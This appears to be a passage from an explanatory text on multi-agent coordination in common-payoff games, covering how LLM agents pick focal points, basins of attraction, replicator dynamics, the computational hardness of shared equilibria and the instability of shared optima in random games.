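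People usually have common names for colours, and one name may stand out. Theorists call an option that stands out a focal point. Language models receive their tasks in words, so they could also use names to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do.

In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and her partner Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a lamp without lowering the score, but "on" could mean either animal. She can also let Bob see the animal, which takes 5 off the score and guarantees a total of 5. Like red in the colour game, this is the best choice without a common convention. Most models signalled instead. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for the cat, GPT-5.2 read it as the dog, and each described its own reading as the natural one. Pairs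 of different models averaged well below 5.

Names also created new ways to fail. Some agents relied on alphabetical order, which puts *cat* before *dog* in English but *Hund* before *Katze* in German. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and a different one had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

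Telling a model that its partner is an identical copy can make it coordinate worse, even though copies should find the same convention natural. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 this, the share of cases in which it paid to show the animal fell from about 75% to about 5%. In the other cases it turned the lamp on for both animals, so Bob could not tell which animal it was. Newer models do not consistently do better. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid to show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

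Hayler and colleagues also added a short instruction to the agents' prompts to avoid arbitrary conventions. All the models they tested on the cat and dog game then chose the safe option. But in games where partners could form a convention as they played, the instruction made agents stay with the safe option and miss the better outcome.

### When it pays to ignore a symmetry

Respecting symmetries can greatly reduce the payoff. If the colour game had no red, the best policy that respects its symmetries would earn 4, while a pair with a convention would earn 12. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that players should know something about a game before they restrict themselves to such policies, especially because the restriction can make an equilibrium harder to compute.

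Players who ignore symmetries can make incompatible choices. In Forkel and colleagues' three-action game, players trained in separate pairs that each pick one of the two conventions earn 2 with their own partners but an average of 0 with other partners, while the third action always earns 1. This can also happen when interests conflict. In the game of chicken, two players who each look for an asymmetric equilibrium may both choose the one that favours themselves and get the worst outcome.

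The best choice depends on how often an agent's partners share its convention. Suppose a partner shares it with probability s, and otherwise has settled on one of the three best colours at random. "Always yellow" then earns 12s + 4(1 − s) = 4 + 8s on average. If all the designers could agree on red, their agents would earn 10, so the convention is better only if s is above 3/4. In the game with three actions, the threshold is 1/2. In the colour game without red, the convention is never worse than choosing at random, because it does equally well with partners that don't share it.

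## Games with several conventions: which one a shared policy learns

In the colour game, the best conventions were equally good, and coordination problems arose when agents from different teams met. When conventions differ in value, even a team trained together can settle on a worse one, such as "always H" in the first taxi game. The outcome of training depends on its starting point and on the team's payoff when its members fail to match.

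### Two conventions

Suppose two players each choose A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. If the shared policy chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is

U(p) = 10p² + 6(1 − p)² = 16p² − 12p + 6.

The slope, 32p − 12, is zero at p = 0.375, where the payoff has its minimum of 3.75. Gradient ascent changes a policy step by step in the direction that raises U fastest, so it climbs to "always A" from any start above 0.375 and to "always B" from any start below it. An optimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here the basin of "always A" covers 62.5% of the possible starts.

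The better of two conventions always has the larger basin. Let a match on A pay a, a match on B pay b, and a mismatch pay c, which is less than both. The boundary between the basins is the p at which both actions do equally well against a partner who follows the policy:

ap + c(1 − p) = cp + b(1 − p), so p = (b − c) / ((a − c) + (b − c)).

If a is greater than b, this is below ½. "Always A" then attracts more than half of the starting points, and a team that starts by tossing a fair coin always reaches it. But the advantage can be tiny. With payoffs of 10 and 9.9, the better convention attracts 50.3% of starting points. With payoffs of 10 and 6 and a payoff of −100 for a mismatch, it attracts 50.9%.

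If the two matches pay the same, the fair coin is exactly on the boundary, and chance decides which convention is learned. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, trained pairs of agents on a game that pays 10 for either match. The agents did not share a policy. Each kept its own running estimate of what its actions earn and chose the action with the higher estimate more and more often. The pairs settled on each convention in about half of the trials.

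Separate policies are somewhat more likely to reach the better convention. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, suppose the players choose A with probabilities p and q. The slopes of the payoff are 16q − 6 in p and 16p − 6 in q, so under gradient ascent p + q rises if it starts above 0.75 and falls if it starts below. Players who start at 0.2 and 0.6 therefore end at "always A", although one of them starts well below 0.375, the threshold for a shared policy. With random starts, separate policies reach the better convention 72% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a shared policy, because two independent starts rarely both lie close to B.

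In larger teams, the better convention loses most of its advantage. Suppose n players earn 10 if all choose A, 6 if all choose B, and 0 otherwise, and each chooses A with probability p. The boundary is where 10pⁿ⁻¹ = 6(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For ten players this is p = 0.486, so learning leads to "always A" from only 51.4% of starting values. A team that starts at p = 0.5 is above the boundary, but all ten players match on average only once in 512 attempts. A program that estimates the slope from a limited number of attempts can therefore easily move p in the wrong direction.

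With three players, even the fair coin can lead to the worse convention. Suppose the payoff is 10 if all three choose A, −8 if exactly two do, 0 if exactly one does, and 6 if nobody does. Against two partners who toss fair coins, choosing A earns

¼ · 10 + ½ · (−8) + ¼ · 0 = −1.5,

and choosing B earns ¼ · (−8) + ½ · 0 + ¼ · 6 = −0.5. The team moves towards B, and the boundary between the basins is at p = 0.54. The trouble is that a near miss on the better convention is costly, while a near miss on the worse one is not.

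### The penalty game

Two players can run into the same problem if they have a third action. Claus and Boutilier study a game in which two conventions are worth 10, one is worth 2, and mixing up the two good ones incurs a penalty k, which is zero or negative:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Let x(a), x(b) and x(c) be the probabilities of the three actions in a shared policy. Then

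- EU(a; x) = 10x(a) + k·x(c)
- EU(b; x) = 2x(b)
- EU(c; x) = 10x(c) + k·x(a)

If the policy starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3, a and c each earn (10 + k)/3 and b earns 2/3, so b is the best response when k is below −8. In that case, the probabilities of a and c fall, and they stay equal because the two actions have the same payoff. As they fall, b earns more, and the team ends up always choosing b, for a payoff of 2.

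If k is between −8 and 0, actions a and c earn more than b at the start. Their probabilities rise together until the policy chooses each of them half the time. This mixture earns (10 + k)/2. It is an equilibrium because a and c earn the same against it and b earns 0.

| Penalty k | Payoff of a or c at the start | Payoff of b at the start | Where an exactly uniform start leads | Payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
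| 0 | 3.33 | 0.67 | half a, half c | 5 |
| −5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | half a, half c | 2.5 |
| −7 | 1 | 0.67 | half a, half c | 1.5 |
| −9 | 0.33 | 0.67 | always b | 2 |
| −100 | −30 | 0.67 | always b | 2 |

With a penalty of −7, the mixture is worth less than "always b". But the mixture is not a local optimum. If the policy chooses a with probability ½ + t and c with probability ½ − t, the payoff is

(10 + k)/2 + (20 − 2k)t²,

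which is higher for any t other than 0. Any noise in training gives one of the two actions a small lead, and the lead grows until the policy always chooses that action and earns 10.

Claus and Boutilier's separate learners show a similar pattern. Early on, each agent explores at random, so both a and c often lead to the penalty. If k is −100, for example, each agent soon assigns low values to both actions, and the pair almost always settles on b. In their experiments, the chance of reaching one of the two good conventions fell as the penalty grew. Agents that observed each other's actions and learned a value for every pair of actions did little better, because they still rated a by its average payoff against their partner's past play, even after learning that matching on a gives 10.

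### Replicator dynamics

For a shared policy, the outcome of a start that is only roughly uniform depends on the learning rule. Replicator dynamics is a rule from evolutionary biology that also serves as a model of learning. In a population of players, the share of those who use an action grows when that action does better than average. For a shared policy x, the rule is

dx(a)/dt = x(a) · (EU(a; x) − U(x)).

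In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, the expected payoff at p = 0.5 is 5 for playing A, 3 for playing B and 4 overall, so p grows at a rate of 0.5 · (5 − 4) = 0.5.

In a common-payoff game, the team's payoff never falls under this rule. The slope of U with respect to x(a) is n · EU(a; x), as the second proof of the theorem showed. Multiplying each slope by the rate at which its probability changes, and adding up, gives

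dU/dt = n · Σ x(a) · (EU(a; x) − U(x))².

The sum is the variance of the actions' payoffs, so it cannot be negative. In the example the variance is 1 and there are two players, so U rises at a rate of 2. U stops rising only when all the actions in use have the same payoff.

Players with conflicting interests have no such guarantee. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes versions of rock-paper-scissors in which the population circles the equilibrium forever. A team cannot do this, because returning to an earlier point would lower its payoff.

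The rule multiplies every change by x(a), so an action with probability 0 stays at 0, even if it would be the best response. Every policy that always takes one action is therefore a resting point, whether or not it is an equilibrium. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, a resting point must be an equilibrium if, for example, the rule converges to it from a start that uses every action, or if it is stable, meaning that a policy that starts close enough to it stays close.

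#### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In biology, a strategy used by nearly everyone in a population is evolutionarily stable if any other strategy dies out when it starts with a small enough share of the population. Hofbauer and Sigmund give two conditions for this. Newcomers who use another strategy must not do better against a resident than residents do. If they do equally well, they must do worse against a newcomer than residents do.

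In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, both conventions are evolutionarily stable. If everyone chooses B, newcomers who choose A spread only if they make up more than 37.5% of the population, the same threshold that separates the two basins. The mixture of a and c in the penalty game is not evolutionarily stable. Newcomers who always choose a earn as much against a resident as residents do, but they earn 10 against each other, whereas a resident earns only (10 + k)/2 against a newcomer.

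Hofbauer and Sigmund also report an equivalent test. A strategy y is evolutionarily stable if and only if it does better against every nearby strategy x than x does against itself. In a two-player common-payoff game, this means that y is a strict local maximum of U. To see why, take any strategy z near y and let x be the midpoint of the two. If yᵀAx denotes the payoff of y against x in the payoff table A, then

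yᵀAx − xᵀAx = ¼(yᵀAy − zᵀAz) = ¼(U(y) − U(z)).

The other terms cancel because y earns the same against z as z earns against y. So y passes the test if and only if U(y) is greater than U(z) for every other z close to y.

For the identical taxis, tossing a fair coin is a strict local maximum and hence evolutionarily stable. Newcomers who always drive to work earn 1.5 with a coin-tossing taxi, the same as coin-tossers earn with each other, but only 1 with another newcomer, so they die out. This stability assumes that partners meet at random, so it does not cover a fixed pair of taxis in which one becomes more likely to drive to work and the other to drive home.

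#### A very heavy penalty

Under replicator dynamics with a very heavy penalty, the team in the penalty game ends at "always b" if the initial gap between x(a) and x(c) is less than a fifth of x(b). The penalty at first outweighs the other payoffs, so the ratios x(a)/x(b) and x(c)/x(b) fall at the same speed, and the difference between them stays almost constant until the rarer of a and c has nearly disappeared. If c is the rarer, only a and b remain, and x(a)/x(b) is then about equal to the initial difference. The team ends at "always a" if 10x(a) is greater than 2x(b), which requires x(a)/x(b) to be above 1/5.

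If b starts at 1/3, the gap between a and c has to be more than 1/15 (about 0.067) to keep the policy from converging to "always b". For example, a start of (0.37, 0.333, 0.297) leads to "always a", but a start of (0.36, 0.333, 0.307) leads to "always b". One in six of all possible starting points leads to "always b", compared with one in 21 without a penalty.

Plain gradient ascent doesn't slow down for rare actions, so it magnifies small differences more. For the same heavy penalty and with b again starting at 1/3, a gap of about 0.003 between a and c is enough to reach one of the good conventions, and only about 5% of all starting points lead to b. With a penalty only slightly beyond −8, even smaller differences are enough under either rule. The exactly uniform start is therefore unusually bad, but it matters in practice because neural networks often start by choosing all actions with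 nearly equal probability.

### Why the best shared policy is hard to find

The best convention is easy to see in these games, but not in general, even for two players whose only payoffs are 0 and 1. Suppose two players each pick a vertex of a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. They earn 1 if an edge joins their vertices and 0 otherwise, including when they pick the same vertex. The graph consists of a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, and a separate edge between vertices 4 and 5.

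Two players with separate policies earn 1 by picking the two ends of any edge. Players with a shared policy have to randomise. If they pick vertices 4 and 5 with probability 1/2 each, they pick different vertices half the time and earn 1/2 on average. If they pick each corner of the triangle with probability 1/3, they pick different corners two thirds of the time and earn 2/3 on average.

The policy on the separate edge is a local optimum. If the players move a small probability m to the triangle and spread it evenly, the payoff is

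U(m) = (2/3)m² + ½(1 − m)²,

which falls from 1/2 until m reaches 3/7 and only then begins to rise. A learner that starts with less than three sevenths of its probability on the triangle, evenly spread within each part of the graph, therefore stops at the edge. By the theorem, neither player can do better alone.

Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the best shared policy in this game earns exactly 1 − 1/s, where s is the number of vertices in the graph's largest clique (a set of vertices in which edges join every pair). The triangle's largest clique has 3 vertices, so the best shared policy earns 2/3.

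Their result follows from a short argument. Suppose a policy uses two vertices that no edge joins. With the other probabilities fixed, the payoff is linear in how the policy divides its probability between these two, because the players earn nothing when they pick them together. The policy can therefore shift all of that probability to one of them without lowering the payoff. Repeating this leaves a policy that uses only the vertices of a clique. On a clique of s vertices, the players earn 1 unless they pick the same vertex, which happens least often, with probability 1/s, when the policy picks all s vertices equally often. The best payoff on the clique is therefore 1 − 1/s, which increases with s.

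So the value of the best shared policy gives the size of the largest clique. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so finding the best shared policy is too. With separate policies, by contrast, any edge of the graph gives the best payoff.

Getting near the best payoff takes less computation than finding it exactly. Suppose k actions are drawn at random from the best shared policy, and each player picks one of these draws uniformly and independently. With probability 1 − 1/k they pick different draws, and then they do as well on average as under the best policy. Otherwise they get at least 0. This policy is therefore at most 1/k below the best on average, so some set of draws must give a policy within 1/k of the best. Its probabilities are multiples of 1/k, so trying every policy of that form is enough to find one this good. With 100 actions and k = 10, there are about 43 trillion such policies,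 so the guarantee has little practical use unless the game is small. It doesn't contradict the NP-hardness result, because cliques of 20 and 21 vertices give payoffs of 0.950 and 0.952, and telling them apart takes a very precise answer.

In the graph with the triangle and the edge, a learner that starts from the uniform policy reaches the triangle, because each corner has two neighbours and each end of the edge has only one. The uniform start fails if we replace the edge with a star, in which a central vertex is joined to five others. Against a partner who picks any of the nine vertices at random, the centre earns 5/9 and a corner of the triangle earns 2/9. Under replicator dynamics, the triangle's total probability rises only from 0.333 to about 0.34, then falls towards zero. The learner ends up picking the centre half the time and one of the five others otherwise, which earns 1/2 instead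 of 2/3. This happens even though no outcome in the game carries a penalty. The centre does well at first because it has many neighbours, but no two of them are joined, so the star's largest clique is an edge.

### The difficulty of finding any equilibrium

Since the best shared policy is hard to find, one might settle for any symmetric equilibrium. Ghosh and Hollender showed that finding one is also hard, but in a weaker sense. A symmetric equilibrium always exists and is easy to check, so finding one can't be NP-hard unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Complexity theorists classify such problems by the argument that guarantees a solution. PPAD contains problems whose solutions are guaranteed by fixed-point arguments like Nash's, and PLS contains problems in which a search that keeps making local improvements must eventually stop. CLS is the overlap of the two, and it also captures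 the problem of finding a point where gradient descent would stop.

Finding a symmetric equilibrium of a two-player symmetric game is PPAD-complete, or as hard as any problem in PPAD, when the players' interests may conflict. Ghosh and Hollender showed that it is CLS-complete when payoffs are common. Common payoffs make the problem easier in principle because an algorithm can search by steadily raising the shared payoff. But researchers still don't expect a fast method for all cases, and evidence from cryptography suggests that none exists.

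To prove this, Ghosh and Hollender start from a problem already known to be CLS-complete, finding a stationary point of a quadratic function whose n variables each lie between 0 and 1. Probabilities must instead add up to 1, so the proof gives each variable x a partner y and adds a large penalty if x + y differs from 1. A spare variable absorbs what is left over so that the total stays fixed. After rescaling, this gives a game with 2n + 1 actions, and any symmetric equilibrium can be translated back into a solution of the original problem.

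The problem is hard if each additional digit of precision may add only modestly to the running time. If moderate precision is enough, gradient descent is efficient, as Ghosh and Hollender note. When a player can gain ε by deviating from the current policy, a gradient step can raise the team payoff by an amount proportional to ε². The payoff is bounded, so the number of steps is at most proportional to 1/ε². Reaching ε = 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 steps, and each further digit multiplies this by 100.

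An approximate equilibrium can be a very bad policy. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, a learner at p = 0.376 earns 3.76 from A and 3.744 from B. This policy is close to the worst shared policy, but a program that stops when no action earns more than 0.02 above another would stop there.

Tewolde and colleagues independently proved a version of the hardness result with five players instead of two, and showed that the problem stays in CLS with any number of players and with symmetries of actions as well. They also showed that an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time if the symmetries leave only a few groups of interchangeable actions. The colour game has two such groups, red and the other three colours, so the algorithm has to find only one probability. In two-player games, an algorithm can check every set of groups that the policy might use. There are 31 such sets for five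 groups and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. The problem is therefore more tractable for a team of many robots with three actions each than for two robots with a thousand.

Tewolde and colleagues also show how sharing a policy can turn an easy game into a hard one. They add a new action to any symmetric two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. If exactly one player takes it, both earn 2, and if both take it, both lose 10. With separate policies, the best outcome is easy to find, since one player takes the new action and the other doesn't. With a shared policy, both players must sometimes take old actions, and in equilibrium their choice among those actions has to be an equilibrium of the original game. Finding a shared equilibrium of the larger game therefore requires solving the original one. If the original equilibrium pays each player 0.5, the shared policy takes the new action with probability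 1/9 and earns each player 0.67. The larger game has common payoffs if the original does.

Giving each player a separate policy does not make the problem easier when the game has many players and a compact description. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies networks in which each player is a vertex and plays a two-player common-payoff game with each neighbour, using the same action in every game. A player's payoff is the sum over its neighbours, so payoffs can differ between players. But when one player deviates, its own payoff and the total over all edges change by the same amount, so the equilibria are the same as in a game where everyone receives the total. For fifty players with two actions each, the full payoff table has about 10¹⁵ entries, while the network needs at most 1,225 tables of four numbers.

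Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of such a network game is CLS-complete, even with two actions per player and no requirement to share a policy. The main obstacle was that earlier proofs relied on squared variables. A shared policy produces squares because two players who draw from the same probabilities both choose a with probability x(a)². With separate policies, the payoff contains only products of different players' probabilities. One can replace x² with the product of two copies of x, but then the copies must be equal at every equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues could not guarantee this in every case, so they built a game with a second way to recover a solution when the copies differ.

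### Starting again, and other remedies

The simplest remedy for a poor convention is to train again from different random starts. Since the payoff is common, the team can compare the results and keep the policy that earns the most. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, a single random start misses the better convention 37.5% of the time. Three starts all miss it about 5% of the time, and five starts all miss it about 0.7% of the time. Emmons and colleagues found that random restarts also help in larger, randomly drawn games, for both gradient-based learning and replicator dynamics.

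Restarts help only if they begin in different places. Emmons and colleagues drew each start uniformly from all possible policies. A neural network with new random weights may still choose all its actions with nearly equal probability, and then every run starts close to the same point. The small differences between these starts are enough to break the tie between a and c in the penalty game if the penalty is moderate. They would not help in the graph with the star, because the learner is not near a boundary between basins. A graph with one triangle and fifty separate edges has 51 local optima, only one of which is worth 2/3, so a random start is much less likely to find that one than in the graph with one edge.

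Claus and Boutilier propose optimistic exploration, in which agents favour actions that could lead to a good joint outcome, even if those actions have done badly on average. In the penalty game, a and c can each lead to 10 and b only to 2, so an optimistic team with a shared policy would stop playing b however large the penalty. It would still have to break the tie between a and c. Optimism doesn't help in the graph game, because every vertex has a neighbour and so could lead to the best payoff of 1.

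With the large entropy bonus used by Forkel and colleagues, every run ends at the same policy, so restarts no longer matter. As in the colour game, the policy's most probable action is the one that does best against a nearly random partner. This is the right choice with two conventions worth 10 and 6, but in the penalty game with k below −8 it leads to "always b". In the graph with the star, the most probable action is the central vertex, and two players who always pick it earn nothing.

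## Random team games: how often the shared optimum is unstable

Restarts can help a team find its best shared policy. No member can then improve the team's payoff by changing alone, but two members who change at the same time may be able to. The identical taxis earn 1.5 by tossing fair coins. They gain 2d² if one raises its probability of driving to work by d and the other lowers its probability by d, but they lose 2d² if both raise it by d, so the fair coin is a saddle point.

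Emmons and colleagues give a general condition for when this happens in their Theorem 5.0.4, which covers changes in which every player slightly adjusts its probabilities, each in its own way. In a non-degenerate common-payoff game (a condition explained below), a symmetric local optimum is also a local optimum among all nearby profiles exactly when it is deterministic. Like the first theorem, this holds for any set of symmetries that the designer imposes.

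The two robots with private needs also have an unstable optimum. Their best shared plan is to be aggressive with probability 1/6 when their need is high, but the team gains 1.5d² if one robot raises this probability by d and the other lowers it by d. In the ten-robot game, "always a" is deterministic and therefore stable.

### The two halves of the proof

Suppose first that the optimum is deterministic, and let each player deviate from its prescribed action with its own small probability. By the first theorem the optimum is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can raise the shared payoff by deviating alone. Non-degeneracy also implies that every player, with at most one exception, lowers the payoff by deviating alone. Two players who deviate together may raise the payoff a lot, but at least one of them lowers it by deviating alone. Both deviate with a probability equal to the product of two small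 probabilities, so for small enough changes the losses outweigh the gain.

In the ten-robot game, the team earns more than 1 only if all ten robots switch from a at the same time, one to b and nine to c. If each robot does its part with probability 0.01, the better outcome happens once in 10²⁰ attempts. All ten stay with a only 90.4% of the time, so they lose almost a tenth of their payoff.

Now suppose that the optimum is mixed. If Auto always plays W, the team still earns 1.5, but Mobile is no longer indifferent and prefers H. So let Auto switch to W with a small probability ε and Mobile switch to H with probability ε, each otherwise tossing its coin. The expected payoff is 2 if both switch and 1.5 otherwise, so the gain is 0.5ε², which is positive for any ε > 0.

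In larger teams, raising the payoff may require more than two players to change their strategies. The proof uses the smallest group whose members can give some other player a strict preference by settling on actions they already use. Non-degeneracy guarantees that such a group exists. The group's members and that player all shift a little probability to the right actions. The payoff rises if all the shifts take effect at once and is otherwise unchanged.

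For example, suppose four agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if an odd number of them choose 1. The best shared policy is a fair coin, which earns 0.5. If up to three agents change their policies in any way, the last agent's coin still makes the total odd half the time. If all four shift their probability of choosing 1, by d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄, the payoff is

½ − 8d₁d₂d₃d₄.

When three agents raise their probability by 0.1 and the fourth lowers its own by 0.1, the team gains 0.0008. According to the theorem, the fair coin is unstable, but a team could stay close to it for a long time.

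### Degenerate games

A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if at least two players are indifferent between their own action and some other one. A mixed equilibrium is degenerate if the payoff is the same for every combination of actions that the players use with positive probability. A game is degenerate if any of its equilibria is. The proof only requires the optimum to be non-degenerate, so it still holds if the game has other equilibria that are degenerate.

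Emmons and colleagues give a game in which the theorem fails:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | −10 | 1 + ε |
| **c** | 1 | 1 + ε | −10 |

If both players choose b with probability β and c with probability γ, the expected payoff is

1 − 11β² − 11γ² + 2εβγ.

For small ε, a shared policy's expected payoff is highest when β and γ are both zero, so "always a" is the best shared policy. Now let the row player choose b with probability η and the column player choose c with probability η. The payoff is 1 + ε if both leave a and 1 otherwise, so the team earns 1 + η²ε on average. "Always a" is therefore unstable, even though it is deterministic. The proof breaks down because a player who leaves a while the other keeps choosing it still earns 1.

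A small penalty when only one player leaves a makes "always a" stable again. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the payoff is 0.99 when exactly one player chooses a. If each player leaves a with probability η, as before, the team loses 0.02η(1 − η) in expectation from single departures and gains 0.1η² from double ones. The loss exceeds the gain when η is below 1/6, so "always a" is a local optimum among all profiles, although the team does better if both players leave a with a probability above 1/6.

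The theorem can also fail for mixed policies. Suppose two taxis can cross a river by either of two bridges and the choice never affects the payoff. Any mixture of the two bridges is then a local optimum among all profiles, even though it isn't deterministic.

### The GAMUT experiment

To find out how often the best shared policy is mixed, Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a suite of programs that generate games for testing algorithms. Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues, in *Run the GAMUT*, introduced it in 2004 and found that the performance of existing algorithms varied greatly across different sets of games. Most GAMUT classes, such as the prisoner's dilemma, lose their essential structure if all players receive the same payoff. Three classes remain, and all of them are totally symmetric:

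- In a RandomGame, every combination of actions has a payoff drawn uniformly between −100 and 100.
- In a CoordinationGame, the payoff is between 0 and 100 if all players choose the same action, and between −100 and 0 otherwise.
- In a CollaborationGame, the payoff is exactly 100 if all players choose the same action, and between −100 and 99 otherwise.

The last two classes gave nearly identical results, so the paper reports only those for CoordinationGames. Exact ties between single-player changes have probability zero in all three classes, so the games are almost surely non-degenerate and the theorem applies.

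The games had two to five players and two to five actions, giving 16 settings, with 100 games of each class per setting. Finding the best shared policy is NP-hard, so Emmons and colleagues searched for it with SLSQP (sequential least squares programming), a standard local optimiser for constrained problems, and with replicator dynamics, the learning rule from the previous section. They ran each method ten times per game from random starting policies and took the best of the 20 results as the "best solution".

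In the CoordinationGames, the best solution was never mixed. This is true by construction, because the best matching payoff is higher than every other payoff. In the RandomGames, it was mixed in 36% to 60% of cases:

| Players | 2 actions | 3 actions | 4 actions | 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 38% | 49% | 59% | 60% |
| 4 | 42% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 45% | 48% | 49% | 47% |
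| Average | 40.3% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 50.8% |
| Theoretical minimum | 33.3% | 40.0% | 42.9% | 44.4% |

The last row follows from a short calculation. With k actions, the best deterministic shared policy has the highest of the k matching payoffs. It can be an equilibrium only if this payoff is higher than the k − 1 payoffs the team would get if one player switched. This requires the highest of 2k − 1 independent draws to be one of the k matching payoffs, which has probability k/(2k − 1). Otherwise one player can gain by switching, and by the first theorem the best shared policy must be mixed. The best shared policy is therefore mixed with probability at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1), for any number of players.

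For two players and two actions, this minimum is the exact probability. The experiment's 36% is within sampling error of it. With 100 games per setting, the standard error is about five percentage points, so much of the variation between settings may be due to chance. In their conference talk, Emmons and colleagues said that "up to 60%" of the optima are unstable. Across all 1,600 RandomGames, about 47% are unstable.

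### How often a single run succeeds

Emmons and colleagues also counted how often each method reached the best solution. The table gives the smallest and largest settings:

| | Random, 2 players, 2 actions | Random, 5 players, 5 actions | Coordination, 2 players, 2 actions | Coordination, 5 players, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of SLSQP | 92% | 31% | 59% | 25% |
| One run of replicator dynamics | 93% | 30% | 58% | 24% |
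| Best of ten runs of SLSQP | 100% | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| Best of ten runs of replicator dynamics | 100% | 87% | 100% | 90% |

Across all settings, a single run succeeded between 24% and 93% of the time, and the best of ten runs succeeded at least 87% of the time. The success rates of the two methods, one an engineering tool and the other a model of evolution, differed by a few percentage points.

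In the CoordinationGames, the optimum is always stable but harder to find, because every convention is a local optimum. With two players and two actions, calculating the boundary between the two basins of attraction for each draw of the payoffs shows that the better convention attracts about 60% of starting points on average. This agrees with the 58% and 59% in the experiment. With five players and five actions, a single run does little better than picking one of the five conventions at random.

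The success rates are probably somewhat too high, because the best solution is only the best one found in the same 20 runs. If the true optimum attracts 5% of starting points, all 20 runs miss it 36% of the time, and a worse policy then counts as the best solution. This error matters less for stability, because a team that trains this way would use the policy it found, and the theorem applies to any symmetric local optimum, whether or not a better one exists.

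### What the share of mixed optima depends on

Emmons and colleagues conclude that instability may be common if real games lack the special structure of CoordinationGames. The games in the experiment were small, with at most 126 different payoffs, and no real task has payoffs drawn at random. There seems to be no published replication on other games. However, mathematicians have studied the two-player case in detail, because it amounts to maximizing a quadratic function over probability distributions.

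Chen (2026), in *Singleton Optimality in Standard Quadratic Programs with the GOE*, drew payoffs from normal distributions with mean zero. The variance was 1 when the two players chose the same action and ½ when they chose different ones. (Chen minimises the function, but reversing all the signs changes nothing here.) As the number of actions n grows, the probability that the best shared policy is mixed behaves like

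2√(2π) · √(log n)/n.

This is about 11% for 100 actions and 1.3% for 1,000. When all payoffs have the same distribution, as in a RandomGame, the theoretical minimum instead rises towards 50%.

The difference comes from the highest payoffs. Among 1,000 matching payoffs, the highest is usually more than three standard deviations above the mean. Mismatched payoffs have a narrower distribution, so one would have to be more than four of its own standard deviations above the mean to beat the highest matching payoff. With only two actions, the narrower distribution has little effect, and the best shared policy is mixed 30% of the time instead of 33%.

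Payoffs like Chen's can easily arise. Suppose the payoff depends on who does what, so that "Auto does i, Mobile does j" and the reverse are separate draws, and a coin decides which taxi takes which role after both have chosen their actions. The team's expected payoff is then the average of the two draws, which has half the variance of a single draw. When both taxis choose the same action, there is only one draw, so the variance is not reduced. The 36% to 60% therefore depends partly on how the games are generated, and a different generator can give a figure close to zero for large games without making matching any better on average.

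Even when the best shared policy is mixed, it typically uses few actions. In Chen's model, the chance that it uses three or more actions shrinks faster than the chance that it uses two. *On sparsity of the solution to a random quadratic optimization problem* (2018) studies how many actions the optimum uses under much broader assumptions about the payoffs.

*The Complexity of Genetic Diversity* (Mehta, Panageas and colleagues, 2014) gives another result for equally distributed payoffs, from research on evolution. The two players are the two copies of a chromosome, the actions are variants of a gene, and the common payoff is the organism's fitness. Both copies come from the same gene pool, which acts as a shared policy. The best known example is sickle-cell disease. One copy of the sickle-cell variant makes malaria less severe, but two copies cause the disease, so where malaria is common the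 population can keep both the sickle-cell variant and the normal one.

Mehta and colleagues proved that with random fitness values, the probability that one player can improve on every deterministic policy by switching variants is at least 1/3 in the limit of many variants. In such a game, a learner that follows replicator dynamics ends at a mixed policy from almost every starting point, and restarting it does not lead to a stable policy.

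### Tiny payoff changes and simultaneous responses

Emmons and colleagues also estimated how much damage instability can do. In the RandomGames whose best solution was mixed, they changed each player's payoffs by an arbitrarily small amount, in the most harmful way possible. Then all players switched to their best responses at once, each assuming that the others would not change.

For the taxis, a tiny private bonus for driving to work is enough to destabilize the shared optimum. Each taxi is indifferent between the two trips while the other tosses a coin, so the bonus makes both drive to work, and the payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. If they respond simultaneously again, both drive home, and they can keep switching together indefinitely.

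The average fall in the payoff was 56% to 65% with two players, 71% to 74% with three, 74% to 83% with four, and 77% to 90% with five. Larger teams probably lose more because the most harmful change leads the team to the worst combination of the actions it uses, and larger teams have more combinations. A policy that mixes two actions has three different payoffs with two players and six with five.

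These percentages depend on where the payoff scale starts. In the XOR game, where every payoff is 1 lower than for the taxis, the same change lowers the payoff from 0.5 to 0, a fall of 100% instead of 33%. The paper doesn't specify which scale it used. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, the expected fall for two players and two actions is 60.0%. The experimental figure is 58.9%, so the payoffs were probably shifted to start at zero.

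The test is also a worst case, because it uses the most harmful bonuses and has both taxis switch completely and at the same time. If the bonuses favored work or home at random for each taxi, the taxis would make different trips half the time and still earn 1.5 on average. If the taxis responded one after the other, Auto would drive to work, Mobile would see this and drive home, and the payoff would be 2.

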